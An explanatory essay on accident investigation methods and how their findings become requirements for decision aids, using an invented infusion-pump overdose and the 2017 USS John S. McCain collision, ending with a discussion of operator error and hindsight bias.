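# Accident investigation and requirements for AI-assisted decision aids

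## What is an accident investigation, and what is a decision aid?

An accident investigation is an organised inquiry into why something went badly wrong, such as an aircraft hitting a hillside, a ship running aground or a patient dying from a painkiller. Each European Union member state must have a permanent, independent authority to investigate aviation accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents as well as highway, rail, pipeline and marine accidents.

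A decision aid is a system that gathers, sorts or assesses information, or recommends what to do, while a person keeps the formal power to decide. Examples include software that ranks emergency calls by urgency and a machine-learning model that marks suspicious patches on an X-ray. When someone relying on such an aid makes a decision that kills someone, investigators have to explain both the person's choice and the machine's output, but they can easily stop after explaining the person's choice.

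### What a safety investigation is for

*Annex 13* (2024), the worldwide standard from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, makes preventing accidents and incidents the sole objective of a safety investigation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) sets the same objective, and its Article 5 bars investigators from apportioning blame or liability. The National Transportation Safety Board (2022) describes its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties.

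Other inquiries into the same event have different aims. A prosecutor asks whether someone committed a crime and whether a court would convict. An employer's disciplinary panel asks whether a member of staff broke a rule, and a civil court asks who must pay. Their work is done once they have settled whether a person or firm was responsible. A safety investigator may have barely started at that point, because knowing who was responsible is not enough to know what to change.

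The inquiries often run at the same time, so lawmakers and armed forces have made rules to keep them separate. The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. The U.S. Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021), which governs investigations of "mishaps" (the military word for accidents), forbids commanders to rely on a safety report when deciding whether to open a legal investigation. Criminal investigators still take priority until they have ruled out a crime as the cause.

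An Air Force safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality for some mishaps. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025) describes the two-part report that results. The factual part goes to a separate legal board, whose own report is public. The privileged part, which contains the confidential testimony and the safety board's deliberations, stays inside the Air Force. According to The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege*, courts have accepted that without the privilege, witnesses would speak less frankly and commanders would lose a tool for preventing mishaps. But the privilege also means that outsiders never see the safety board's own argument about why the mishap happened, so a designer at another firm or in another country has to work from what is public.

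### From evidence to recommendation

The work usually goes through five stages, which overlap in practice. Investigators secure evidence first because it decays. Under EU rules, nobody may disturb the site before investigators arrive, except for safety, to help the injured, or with the express permission of the authorities in control there. The rules also require everyone involved to act to prevent recordings from being erased. The NTSB requires an aircraft's operator to keep all its records, including internal memoranda about the accident, until the Board agrees otherwise. Recollection is most accurate shortly after the event, so Air Force investigators separate the witnesses before they can discuss it. For a decision aid, the equivalent of wreckage is data on what the screen showed, which version of the software was running, and what the user clicked.

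Investigators next build a timeline. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022), a guide for sorting the human causes of mishaps, they work out what happened before they ask why. The timeline may begin long before the day of the mishap. Air Force boards must start from the initial actions, which can include design problems, badly written directives or a poor training programme.

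In the analysis, an Air Force board describes how the person should have done each important action, how they actually did it, why the two differed and what effect the difference had. Several formal methods exist for tracing causes further back. After the analysis come the findings, each of which is a single sentence about a single event or condition. Read in order, they should explain the accident from the first action to the last injury without a gap in the logic.

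The purpose of an accident investigation is to produce safety recommendations, but in European law a recommendation is only a proposal. The authority that receives it must consider it and then decides what to do.

Civil and military investigators work to very different timetables. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* gives a state 30 days to produce a preliminary report and encourages it to publish a final one within 12 months. An Air Force board has about 30 days for the whole investigation. It spends a week to ten days on facts and interviews and two weeks on findings and recommendations, then presents its report to the command that convened it. That command may accept the report or send the board back to investigate further. European civil authorities have a stricter independence requirement, as they must be independent of regulators and of anyone else whose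 interests could conflict with their task. The EU regulation that requires this does not cover military aircraft unless a member state chooses to include them.

### Causes, in one invented case

Investigators use several words for causes, and an invented case shows how they differ. A nurse on a night shift sets up a painkiller for a patient. The doctor has ordered 2 milligrams an hour. The infusion pump, which pushes the drug out of a syringe, calculates its speed from the strength of the solution. It uses a default of 1 milligram per millilitre, which the nurse confirms. But the hospital pharmacy changed supplier three months ago, and the new syringes hold 5 milligrams per millilitre. The pump divides 2 by 1 and runs at 2 millilitres an hour, which delivers 2 × 5 = 10 milligrams an hour. This is five times the order, and the patient stops breathing before morning.

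The nurse's confirmation is the *active failure*, an act or omission by someone at the scene that directly precedes the accident. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses in design, staffing, training or management that were present before the accident. Here they include the stale default, the lack of any procedure for the pharmacy to tell whoever maintains the pump's settings about a new product, and having one nurse look after fourteen patients at night. The U.S. Department of Defense points out that latent conditions can lie dormant for years. *Patient safety and patient assessment in pre-hospital care*, a study protocol on emergency care, lists poorly adapted equipment and poor working schedules among its examples from health-care organisations.

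Definitions of "cause" differ. *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), from the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA), quotes the international definition: actions, omissions, events or conditions, or some combination of them, that led to the accident. A *contributing factor* can be any of the same things, if the accident would have been less likely or less severe without it. The U.S. Air Force applies much the same test to "cause", which it defines as a deficiency whose correction would likely have prevented or mitigated the harm. So a civil investigator might list the pump's default as a contributing factor, because a nurse who had to type in the strength could still have typed 1 out of habit, while an Air Force board with the same facts might treat the default as a possible cause. IFALPA wants investigators to drop "causes"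 from final reports.

The Air Force board would not name the default itself as a cause. Under its rules an object should almost never count as causal, and the board instead names whoever was responsible for keeping the object right, unless that party took every step one could reasonably expect. This rule is useful for software because it directs attention to the people who designed, configured and approved it. The board would not name the nurse either, if her conduct was reasonable in the circumstances. The Department of the Air Force instruction holds that "cause does not imply blame", but if a board names only people who behaved unreasonably, most readers will take the name as blame, whatever the Air Force intends.

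A *root cause* is a cause at which an investigation stops because the investigators judge that removing it would prevent recurrence. The *Human Factors Analysis and Classification flip book*, an older U.S. Navy guide, tells investigators to keep asking "why?" until they can point to specific processes, policies or procedures that did not work. Suppose a patient got too much of a drug because the pump ran too fast. The pump ran too fast because its default drug strength was wrong, and nobody had updated the default because nobody had the job of doing so. The evidence doesn't show which stopping point is right, but the choice largely determines the remedy. One team might stop at the nurse and recommend retraining, another at the default and recommend a blank field, and a third at the missing procedure.

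### What an aid does, and where it stops being one

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions that a machine can take over into four classes, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A modern version of the pump could do all four by reading a barcode on the syringe, calculating a rate, proposing a setting and driving the plunger. Designers can automate one function heavily and leave another entirely to people, so each function has its own level of automation.

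A decision aid gathers information, assesses it and recommends what to do. Automatic action begins when the system carries out a choice that no person has made. The word "automation" covers both. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the U.S. aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. The pump in the invented case was a decision aid until the nurse pressed "confirm". The motor then ran on its own, but it was carrying out her decision.

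Some designs are borderline. A system might announce that it will act in ten seconds unless someone objects. A person can still stop it, but it will act if no one responds, even if that is because the operator is looking at another screen. It makes sense to class this as automatic action with an override. A system that waits for a click is still a decision aid by the definition above, even if the person has four seconds to respond and no other source of information. Investigators then have to establish in each case whether the person could exercise meaningful judgment.

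Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes human work rather than simply replacing parts of it. With the pump, the nurse checks a rate instead of calculating it, which requires different habits and gives her less reason to look at the syringe.

### Time pressure, hazards and requirements

Checking gets harder in a *high-tempo setting*, where cases arrive faster than a person can fully examine them or must be settled in seconds or minutes. An operator who receives 60 alerts an hour and needs four minutes to check each one properly can check only 15. She must accept or dismiss the other 45 based on what the aid shows her. Greater diligence would not reduce that number, but fewer alerts, quicker checks or a second operator would.

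*Situation awareness* is a person's current grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The nurse knew the pump was running at 2 millilitres an hour, but she thought this meant 2 milligrams. She therefore expected the patient to be in less pain, when the patient was close to respiratory arrest.

A *hazard* is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. On the ward, the hazard was the mismatch between the strength in the pump's memory and the strength in the syringe, and it had existed for three months before it hurt anyone. The psychologist James Reason compared the defences against hazards to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes every barrier as having holes that open and close at random, with harm following when the holes line up. Other nurses may well have prevented harm during those three months by reading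 the label and correcting the number. The Department of Defense asks its investigators to analyse near misses as rigorously as grave mishaps because the same latent failures are often present in both.

A *requirement* specifies what a system must do, under which conditions and to what measurable standard. For example, a test engineer could check this requirement in an afternoon: "When the strength on the syringe's barcode differs from the strength in the pump's settings, the pump must refuse to start and must display both numbers within two seconds." "Nurses must take more care" is not a requirement, because it doesn't specify a system action, a condition or a measurable standard.

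### What an accident can add

What can a designer learn from an accident that they could not have known before, and what do later users lose if investigators look no further than the person at the controls?

The answer to the first question depends partly on what the designer already knew. When a mishap involves a system, an Air Force board must find out whether the office in charge of that system had already identified the hazards that contributed. If it had, the lesson concerns how people judged and handled the risk; otherwise, the accident has revealed a hazard the office had not identified. The pump's manufacturer could work out at a desk that a default might go out of date. It would have had far more trouble learning there that this pharmacy changes suppliers without telling the ward, or that at four in the morning a nurse confirms the screen in under two seconds, a habit she formed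 before the supplier changed, when the default was always right.

If the inquiry looks no further than the nurse, the hospital retrains or dismisses her, the default stays at 1 milligram per millilitre, and the next nurse sees the same screen. *Human Error Analysis and Modeling of Medication-Related Adverse Events in Taiwan*, a study of 37 events at one hospital, gives some support to the concern that remedies aimed only at front-line errors leave underlying causes in place. It found decision errors by staff and faults in organisational processes at almost the same rate, about 48% each. The sample is small, and the study's classification scheme has a level for organisational causes, which makes them easier to find. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* notes that the assumptions in an accident model shape the results of any analysis that relies on it.

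Lessons from accidents in one field may also apply in another. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* reviews research which found that accidents in different industries have similar causes, so the designer of a hospital system has reason to read about cockpits. These lessons are somewhat harder to apply to AI aids. The pump's default was one number in a table that anyone could have looked up, but the maker of an aid based on a machine-learning model often cannot list in advance what it will output for each input, so more of its hazards may be discovered only in use.

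## How do investigators get from an accident to its causes?

Investigators need a method to get from a timeline to causes, and the method they choose affects which causes they find. A good example is the collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore on 21 August 2017, in which ten American sailors died. The destroyer's logs recorded events to the second, and both the US Navy and the NTSB published findings, so one can apply several methods to nearly the same facts. The destroyer's touch-screen steering console carried out orders and did not recommend any, but the crew relied on its screens to know who was steering the ship. For more than two minutes, the crew was wrong about who was steering.

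### What happened on the bridge

The helmsman normally controlled both steering and speed from one station, but a "lee helmsman" at the next station could take over either. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for ProPublica, report that the captain had lost faith in the system. It had raised 63 alerts that August, most of them about steering, and most were quickly fixed. At 4:36 a.m. he ordered steering into "backup manual" mode, which gave him more direct control. In the normal mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button to transfer steering between them. Backup manual let any station take steering on its own, so that sailors elsewhere in the ship could still steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

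At 5:19, in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust speed at the same time. He ordered the lee helmsman to take over speed control. The timeline in the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017) lists what happened next.

| Time | Event | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | The lee helm station takes control of steering, and the rudder moves to centre | 230° |
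| 5:21:00 | The helmsman reports that he has lost steering | 229° |
| 5:22:07 | The left propeller slows on the captain's order, but the right one does not | 216° |
| 5:23:01 | Sailors in the stern take steering, lose it to the bridge 15 seconds later, then regain it | 195° |
| 5:23:24 | The lee helm station finally matches the two propellers | 183° |
| 5:23:58 | The tanker's bow strikes the McCain's left side | about 177° |

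The steering worked throughout. The helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder against the current, so the ship began to drift left once the rudder centred. The two throttles normally moved together, but they had become unlinked during the transfer of steering control, so when the lee helmsman reduced speed he slowed only one propeller. Investigators never established who had transferred the steering, and all three sailors at the console denied doing it. The NTSB concluded only that someone had probably made the transfer from the lee helm station, according to its 27 findings, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker.

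The two official explanations differ a good deal. A US Navy statement attributed the collision primarily to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance", with poor knowledge of the console as a major contributing factor. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* identifies the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It treats the crew's confusion and the use of backup manual mode as contributing factors. The Board also found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely, but it left this out of the probable cause, so anyone who reads only the probable cause would not learn that the design mattered.

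### Asking why

The simplest method is the chain of whys, as with the infusion pump. For the McCain, the questions might run like this:

1. Why did the ships collide? The McCain turned left into the tanker's path.
2. Why did it turn? Its rudder was at centre, and nobody corrected the drift.
3. Why did nobody correct it? The helmsman thought he had lost steering.
4. Why did he think so? His wheel had no effect, because the lee helm station had control.
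5. Why did the lee helm have control? Someone moved steering there by accident while trying to move the throttles.
6. Why could one person do that? In backup manual mode, nobody at the other station had to agree.
7. Why was the ship in that mode? After months of false alarms, the captain distrusted the automated ones.

Hospitals often teach this technique as the "5 whys". Here, the fifth answer is a slip of the finger, which suggests retraining. The sixth suggests changing the console, and the seventh suggests fixing the false alarms. The limit of five is arbitrary, and an analyst who merged two questions would have reached the console within it. Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, notes that the World Health Organization and the English National Health Service promote the technique, but that its popularity is not based on evidence that it works.

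A chain also follows only one line of events, and the chain above leaves out the propellers. The ship turned about 13 degrees between the helmsman's report and the order to slow down, then another 33 degrees while the propellers were mismatched. Its rate of turn roughly doubled over that time. A brief left-rudder command from the stern contributed to the turn, but an analyst who asked only about the lost steering would miss much of why the ship ended up where it did.

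A cause tree is a branching diagram of the conditions that led to an accident. The analyst puts the accident at the top, writes below it every condition that had to hold, and then repeats this for each condition. An "and" joins conditions that were all necessary, while an "or" joins alternatives that would each have been enough. The McCain collision required the ship to turn left, *and* the crew to fail to stop the turn, *and* the tanker to stay on course. Under the left turn, the analyst would put the centred rudder, the mismatched propellers and the command from the stern.

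To decide whether something belongs in the tree, the analyst asks whether the accident would probably have happened without it. The NTSB applied this test several times. The Alnic had fewer people on its bridge than its company's rules required, but the NTSB thought more people were unlikely to have changed the outcome, so it recorded the broken rule without counting it as a cause. It also found that the John S. McCain's crew would have regained steering and probably avoided the collision if they had pressed the emergency override button at the helm when steering first seemed to fail.

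This test becomes less reliable for causes further back in time. It is fairly easy to work out what a ship would have done with its rudder to the right, but much harder to say what a better-trained crew would have done, because they might have avoided this mistake and made a different one.

The tree leads to a requirement aimed at the transfer itself:

*In every steering mode, the console must move control of steering only after an operator at each of the two stations has confirmed the move within the previous ten seconds, unless an operator uses the emergency override.*

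The ten seconds is only an example, and a designer would need trials to set it. The exception matters because the original designers had a good reason for letting one station take over alone. A requirement that banned this outright would prevent a repeat of the accident in the Singapore Strait but leave the ship without steering after a missile hit.

### Looking at every level

Investigators use Reason's Swiss cheese model to look beyond the last person who could have prevented the harm, but the model does not specify what a hole in a layer of defence looks like. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann listed kinds of holes in their Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which has four levels. The Department of Defense guide to mishap investigation is a later version of HFACS.

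*Unsafe acts* are what people at the scene did or failed to do. On the McCain they included accidentally transferring steering control, slowing only one propeller, and failing to warn nearby ships by radio, which the captain's standing orders required. HFACS separates errors, where someone did not mean to do the wrong thing, from violations, where someone knowingly broke a rule. The missing radio call could be either, since the crew may have decided not to make it or forgotten it during three frantic minutes.

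*Preconditions* are the circumstances that made those acts more likely. The NTSB found that the watchstanders, particularly the lee helmsman, were acutely fatigued. It was still dark. Each screen showed which station controlled steering, but in a small box with green text only slightly larger than ordinary document type. Several of the sailors had come from a cruiser with a different steering system.

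*Unsafe supervision* covers the people who prepared and directed the crew. The chief petty officer responsible for training the helmsmen had received between 30 minutes and an hour of instruction on the system. He had approved the sailors who came from the cruiser without training them properly. The captain had rejected advice to bring in a larger and more specialised watch team before entering the strait, because he wanted his sailors to sleep another hour.

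*Organisational influences* are decisions made higher in the organisation. Higher commands had waived a requirement to have a specialist technician on board. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations. The Navy had bought the system partly to run a bridge with fewer people.

An investigator who has to fill in all four levels will find it harder to stop at what the sailor did. Standard categories also let a navy count causes across several hundred mishaps and see whether fatigue keeps turning up.

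But sorting facts into categories does not explain how one led to another. Fatigue and small green text would both count as preconditions, and we cannot use the scheme to determine whether a well-rested sailor would have read the text. The scheme is also a problem for equipment designers because it counts the console as part of the operator's surroundings. Investigators can easily record the console as a fact about the bridge, like darkness, and never ask who chose the text size.

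A designer who took the preconditions seriously could write this requirement:

*Every station must show which station controls steering. When tested in darkness at the end of a night watch, at least 95 out of 100 watchstanders must name that station correctly within two seconds.*

This requirement specifies that tired people must be able to read the display in the dark, whereas the usual one asks only for a readable display. The McCain's green text would probably have passed a test with engineers in a bright office.

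Most of the findings at the upper levels lead to requirements for the Navy rather than for the console. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight Led to Fatal Ship Collision* (2019) lists seven recommendations, and only one directly concerns system design. It is that the Navy should follow an international standard on design for human use when it modernises complex ship systems. The others cover such things as better manuals, proper rest, and making sure helmsmen have demonstrated that they can use every function.

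### Asking what each person knew

In *Applying systems thinking to analyze and learn from events*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questions common assumptions about causality and operator error and proposes alternatives based on systems thinking. In her method, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), an accident happens because the people and machines that were supposed to keep a system safe did not control it adequately. These controllers can be sailors, admirals, companies or software. Each one gives commands, gets feedback about their effects, and acts on a model of the situation.

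CAST has five steps. Brower (2025) used them in *Destructive Behaviors in Naval Shipyards*, a thesis that Leveson supervised, to study suicides and other harm among sailors during the overhaul of an aircraft carrier. He gathered the basic facts, drew a diagram of who controlled whom from the US Congress down to the ship's medical staff, examined each controller's part in the harm, looked for flaws in the structure as a whole, and drew up a programme of improvements.

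The table applies the middle step to four controllers in the McCain collision, using evidence that Miller and colleagues gathered from interviews and Navy records.

| Controller | Responsible for | Feedback | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmsman | Holding the course | A wheel that had no effect, and a small box of green text naming the station in control | The steering had failed |
| Lee helmsman | Setting the speed | A box on the screen for joining the throttles, which he remembered ticking | Both propellers would slow together |
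| Captain | The safety of the ship | A rudder indicator at zero while the ship swung left, after months of false steering alarms | Something was wrong with the steering |
| Navy leaders ashore | Equipment, training and staffing | A fault-tracking database with no reports about the system until after the collision | The system would make navigation safer with fewer people on watch |

The captain's behaviour makes much more sense in this form. The rudder indicator was correct, and the ship was turning largely because of its propellers, but he and his second in command kept looking at the steering because it had caused so much trouble before. He chose backup manual mode because he thought the system's automated functions were too complex for crowded waters, and two other captains he had discussed it with agreed. Nobody had made clear to him that the mode he considered safer also removed a safeguard.

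The same questions help explain a strange event near the end. The helm and stern stations each had a large red button that transferred steering control to the station where it was pressed. Many of the crew believed that the button on the bridge sent control to the stern. So when an officer ordered the stern to take over, a sailor on the bridge pressed the button there to help, which took the steering back. Under HFACS, this is an unsafe act. Under CAST, the analyst also has to find out where the belief came from, and that search leads to an instruction booklet that no longer matched the software.

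CAST would lead to a requirement about feedback:

*When someone turns the wheel at a station that does not control steering, that station must sound a tone and display the name of the controlling station within one second.*

The requirement from the cause tree is meant to prevent an accidental transfer, while this one helps the crew recover from a transfer whatever its cause. That is a considerable advantage here because investigators never found out exactly how the transfer happened. A crew with this console would have learned by about 5:20:45 that the steering was working and that the man at the next station had control of it. But the crew had learned to expect false alarms, so they could easily have missed an extra tone among them. CAST gives the analyst a reason to notice this problem, because the table already includes the captain's history with the alarms.

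CAST takes a lot of work, and its diagram can keep growing. An analyst could add the contractor, the shipyard, the Navy's budget office and Congress to the table above, and would need evidence about what each of them believed. After a fatal accident, people's accounts of what they believed are not always reliable, particularly when they face prosecution. The captain faced a homicide charge before he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

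The Navy's next step is a reason to examine beliefs and feedback as well as acts. Its collision report had criticised the captain for ordering an unplanned split between steering and speed control without clear notification. Within months, the Navy instructed every destroyer with the system to divide those two jobs between two sailors whenever they used it. The captain's decision was dangerous in heavy traffic with a crew that had barely practised it, but the arrangement he wanted was sensible. An investigator who looked only at his act might have recommended a ban on splitting the helm, which would have ruled out a good practice.

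### Maps and functions

Two other methods are common in research. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, developed the AcciMap, a diagram with the government at the top, physical events at the bottom, and regulators, company managers and staff in between. Arrows connect decisions at one level to their effects at another. On an AcciMap of the McCain, one arrow might run from the Navy's wish for smaller bridge crews to the purchase of the console, and another from the console to the helmsman's confusion. HFACS doesn't show these connections. But an AcciMap has no fixed list of categories, so two analysts can draw quite different maps of the same accident, and results are hard to total across many maps.

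In Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the analyst first lists the functions that people and machines perform in ordinary work and describes each by its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. The analyst then looks for how normal variations in several functions can combine into an accident, even if none of them counts as a failure.

The separated throttles are a good case for FRAM. A petty officer was transferring the throttles one at a time. He had moved the first when the helmsman called out that he had lost steering. An order came to announce the emergency to the whole ship, and the petty officer rightly did so, leaving the transfer half done. The lee helmsman later finished it in a hurry. Each man acted reasonably, but the timing was bad. A designer who saw this might combine the two transfers into a single action, so that an interruption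 could not leave the ship with one throttle at each station.

### Where to stop, and whether analysts agree

Every method leaves the investigator to decide how far back to go. Rasmussen observed that analysts tend to stop when the evidence runs out, or when they reach something familiar that they know how to fix. These reasons are practical and have little to do with what caused the accident. For example, a training department is likely to find that poor training was a cause, because it knows how to fix poor training.

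In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding goes back further than either official investigation and traces the collision to the way the Navy acquired the console, beginning with its 2008 contract with Northrop Grumman. He compares his explanation with two other theories. In the theory of "normal accidents", disasters are unavoidable when a system is so complex and tightly connected that small problems spread before anyone understands them. Researchers who study "high reliability organisations" reply that good training and a habit of learning from mistakes can keep such systems safe. Ding argues that both groups start too late, because they look only at what happens after the software reaches its users. In his view, accidents are more likely when the military asks for users' opinions only at the end of development, when it can no longer change the basic design.

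His evidence on the McCain is fairly strong. Sailors regularly disabled the touch screen because accidental taps moved the rudder. The Navy had not consulted its own specialists in designing for human use. When it surveyed its crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred physical controls, and the Navy decided to install physical throttles on its destroyers.

Ding's account calls for caution because he is testing his own theory on four cases that he chose himself. Also, according to Miller and colleagues, the system had operated for years without a major incident, so the way the Navy bought it cannot on its own explain why this ship crashed on this night. Ding accepts that better training and better decisions could have partly made up for the design. His account and the NTSB's are compatible, but they imply spending money on different remedies.

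In 2009, after studying a set of accident investigation manuals, Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Hollnagel called this general pattern "what you look for is what you find". Each manual contained assumptions about how accidents happen. They argued that the causes investigators find reflect those assumptions and then become the list of things to fix. Since they examined manuals, their study is better evidence of what investigators learn to look for than of what they find in practice. The McCain case is at least consistent with their argument. The Navy said in its report that it was focusing on the performance of its ships, and the causes it listed were mistakes and gaps in knowledge on the ship.

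Even when analysts use the same method, they can classify the same accident differently. Studies of whether analysts using HFACS agree with one another have had mixed results. Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock (2010) studied a version that the Australian Defence Force used for air traffic control incidents. Analysts often disagreed with one another, both on detailed descriptions and on broad categories. They were also inconsistent with their own earlier classifications when they repeated the work months later.

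Awatef Ergai and colleagues (2016) reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked 125 safety professionals who had just finished a two-day course to classify 95 causes from real industrial accidents, and found the system reliable. Ergai's co-authors included Shappell and Wiegmann, who created HFACS. The task may explain much of the difference in results. Ergai's participants received causes that someone else had already extracted, with five chosen to represent each category, while the Australian analysts worked from incident reports, which are much messier. Trained people can probably sort clear examples similarly, but an investigator at a real accident has to identify the causes first, and the evidence for agreement in that situation is much weaker.

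High agreement among analysts would not prove that they were right. Investigators who had all learned to classify a misread screen as "inattention" would agree perfectly, even if the cause was something else.

### The argument over root cause analysis

Hospitals have had the longest public argument about these methods. Since 1997 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required them to do a root cause analysis after the most serious events. "Root cause analysis" is a general name for a structured investigation that may include a chain of whys, a cause tree or both.

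*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2016) identifies eight difficulties with the way health care uses the method. The name encourages people to look for a single root cause. Many investigations are poor, internal politics can influence the results, and the remedies are often weak. Hospitals also tend to study one incident at a time within one organisation, so they may treat a problem with a widely used pump as a local mistake. Peerally and colleagues still see potential in the method, but they think health care borrowed it from other industries without enough attention to what had made it work there.

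*Root Cause Analysis*, an introduction for people working in patient safety, raises a similar concern about the word "cause". Labelling one or two of the holes in the layers as causes can distract from how the layers fit together, and some people would prefer to call the method "systems analysis".

The consultancy Patient Safety Solutions defended root cause analysis in *Forget Brexit* (2016), a reply to Peerally and colleagues. It agreed with them about most of the method's pitfalls but still called it probably the most important learning tool available to an organisation with a good safety culture. When more critical papers appeared the next year, the consultancy repeated its defence in *Trolling the RCA* (2017) and insisted that the method was not dead.

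The two sides are closer than these titles suggest. Both think that careful investigation is useful and that many hospital investigations aren't careful enough. They disagree about how much the method is to blame. Its defenders say it needs a good culture of safety. If it works only in organisations that are already good at learning, requiring every hospital to use it will produce many reports and little learning. I expect the same of CAST, which takes more skill and time.

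### Does one method prevent more accidents?

Nobody appears to have shown that CAST's recommendations save more lives than those of other methods. *Root Cause Analysis* notes that few data support the effectiveness of even root cause analysis, which is widely used, and that hospitals have no agreed way to follow up its results. Brower compared the recommendations from his CAST analysis with those of the Navy's own investigation, but such a comparison can only show that the recommendations differ, not that CAST's save more lives.

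A direct test of an investigation method would be very slow, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose that one fleet averages two serious collisions a year, and a similar fleet with a better method of investigation averages one. Researchers would need to watch both fleets for roughly 23 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, because such small numbers vary so much by chance. During that time, both fleets would change their ships, crews and routes. Even if the investigators found the right causes, the result would also depend on whether anyone carried out their recommendations.

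The requirements that come out of an investigation are far easier to test. Researchers could put several crews in a simulator of the McCain's bridge, move the steering to the lee helm without warning, and time how long each crew took to find it. Half would use the original display and half one that sounded a tone and named the station in control. If the second group found the steering in five seconds and the first group took two minutes, the Navy would have a good reason to change the console, whichever method had suggested the change.

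## When does "operator error" explain an accident?

"Operator error" is sometimes the right explanation of an accident. To check whether it is, it helps to write the explanation out as an argument:

1. The accident would not have happened without something the operator did or failed to do.
2. The operator had a better option and could reasonably have chosen it, given what they knew at the time.
3. Correcting or replacing the operator would prevent the accident from happening again.

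If all of this is true, an investigator can reasonably accept operator error as the explanation. Investigators can often show easily that the operator's act mattered, and may be tempted to assume the rest without checking.

### Did the act make a difference?

Some errors make no difference to the outcome, as with the tanker Alnic's undersized bridge crew. In other accidents the operator's act did matter, but so did many other things. Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*), each of which had to meet an "if eliminated" test (reprinted by World of Aviation). The pilots' actions and Boeing's software design could both meet such a test, so showing that the crash depended on the pilots is not a reason to single them out from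 the other factors.

Operator error is even easier to find when omissions count as errors. If a designer gives an operator the job of catching a machine's failures, any failure that gets through also involves an omission by the operator. That omission will then be a necessary part of almost every accident with the machine, however bad the machine is.

### What could the operator have known?

People who judge an operator's decision after an accident know the outcome, which the operator did not know when making it. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows about it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on this bias with students in Israel.

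In the basic experiment, students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened, but for three of these groups the sentence was false. Fischhoff ran this experiment six times, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than students who had read only the account. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. In one run, the estimate for a British victory rose from 34% to 57%.

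The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the account on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". It scored 4.3 among students who did not know the outcome, 5.8 among those who had read of a British victory and 4.1 among those who had read of a Gurkha victory. This is a serious problem for investigators, because knowing the outcome affects which facts look like warnings. Someone who knows that the infusion pump's default was wrong will see the number on the syringe label as the most important thing on the ward, even though it was one of many labels to the nurse.

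Fischhoff then tested whether people could set the outcome aside. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average, which was not significantly better than before. Another 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered, and those who knew the outcome overestimated by 8.7 points. Telling an investigator to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to work.

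Replications of the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three. One, with 890 participants, found a moderately large effect, and the other two count as failures. Hindsight bias is probably real, since researchers have found it in many other settings, but the 10.8 points are a poor guide to how far a professional investigator's judgment shifts.

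A related problem is *outcome bias*, in which people rate the same decision as worse because it ended badly. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated a 1988 experiment with 692 participants instead of the original 20. Unlike in the original, each participant saw only one version of the outcome, which is closer to the position of an investigator, who sees only the outcome that happened.

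Investigators can reduce these biases by reconstructing the decision from the operator's point of view. The principle of *local rationality* is that people do what makes sense to them given their knowledge, goals and attention at the time. If an act looks senseless, the investigator probably hasn't yet found out what the operator was looking at or trying to do.

Research on naturalistic decision making examines how experienced people decide in real, fast-changing conditions. The psychologist Gary Klein and others found that these people seldom compare options. Instead, they recognise a situation as a familiar kind and do what has worked before. An investigator should therefore ask what kind of situation the operator thought it was.

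In 1970 a DC-9 carrying a university football team crashed in West Virginia, killing all 75 people on board. Investigators, who had a recording of the cockpit conversation, established that the pilots had descended below the minimum altitude without seeing the runway. They could not determine why, and they did not examine the decision to keep descending.

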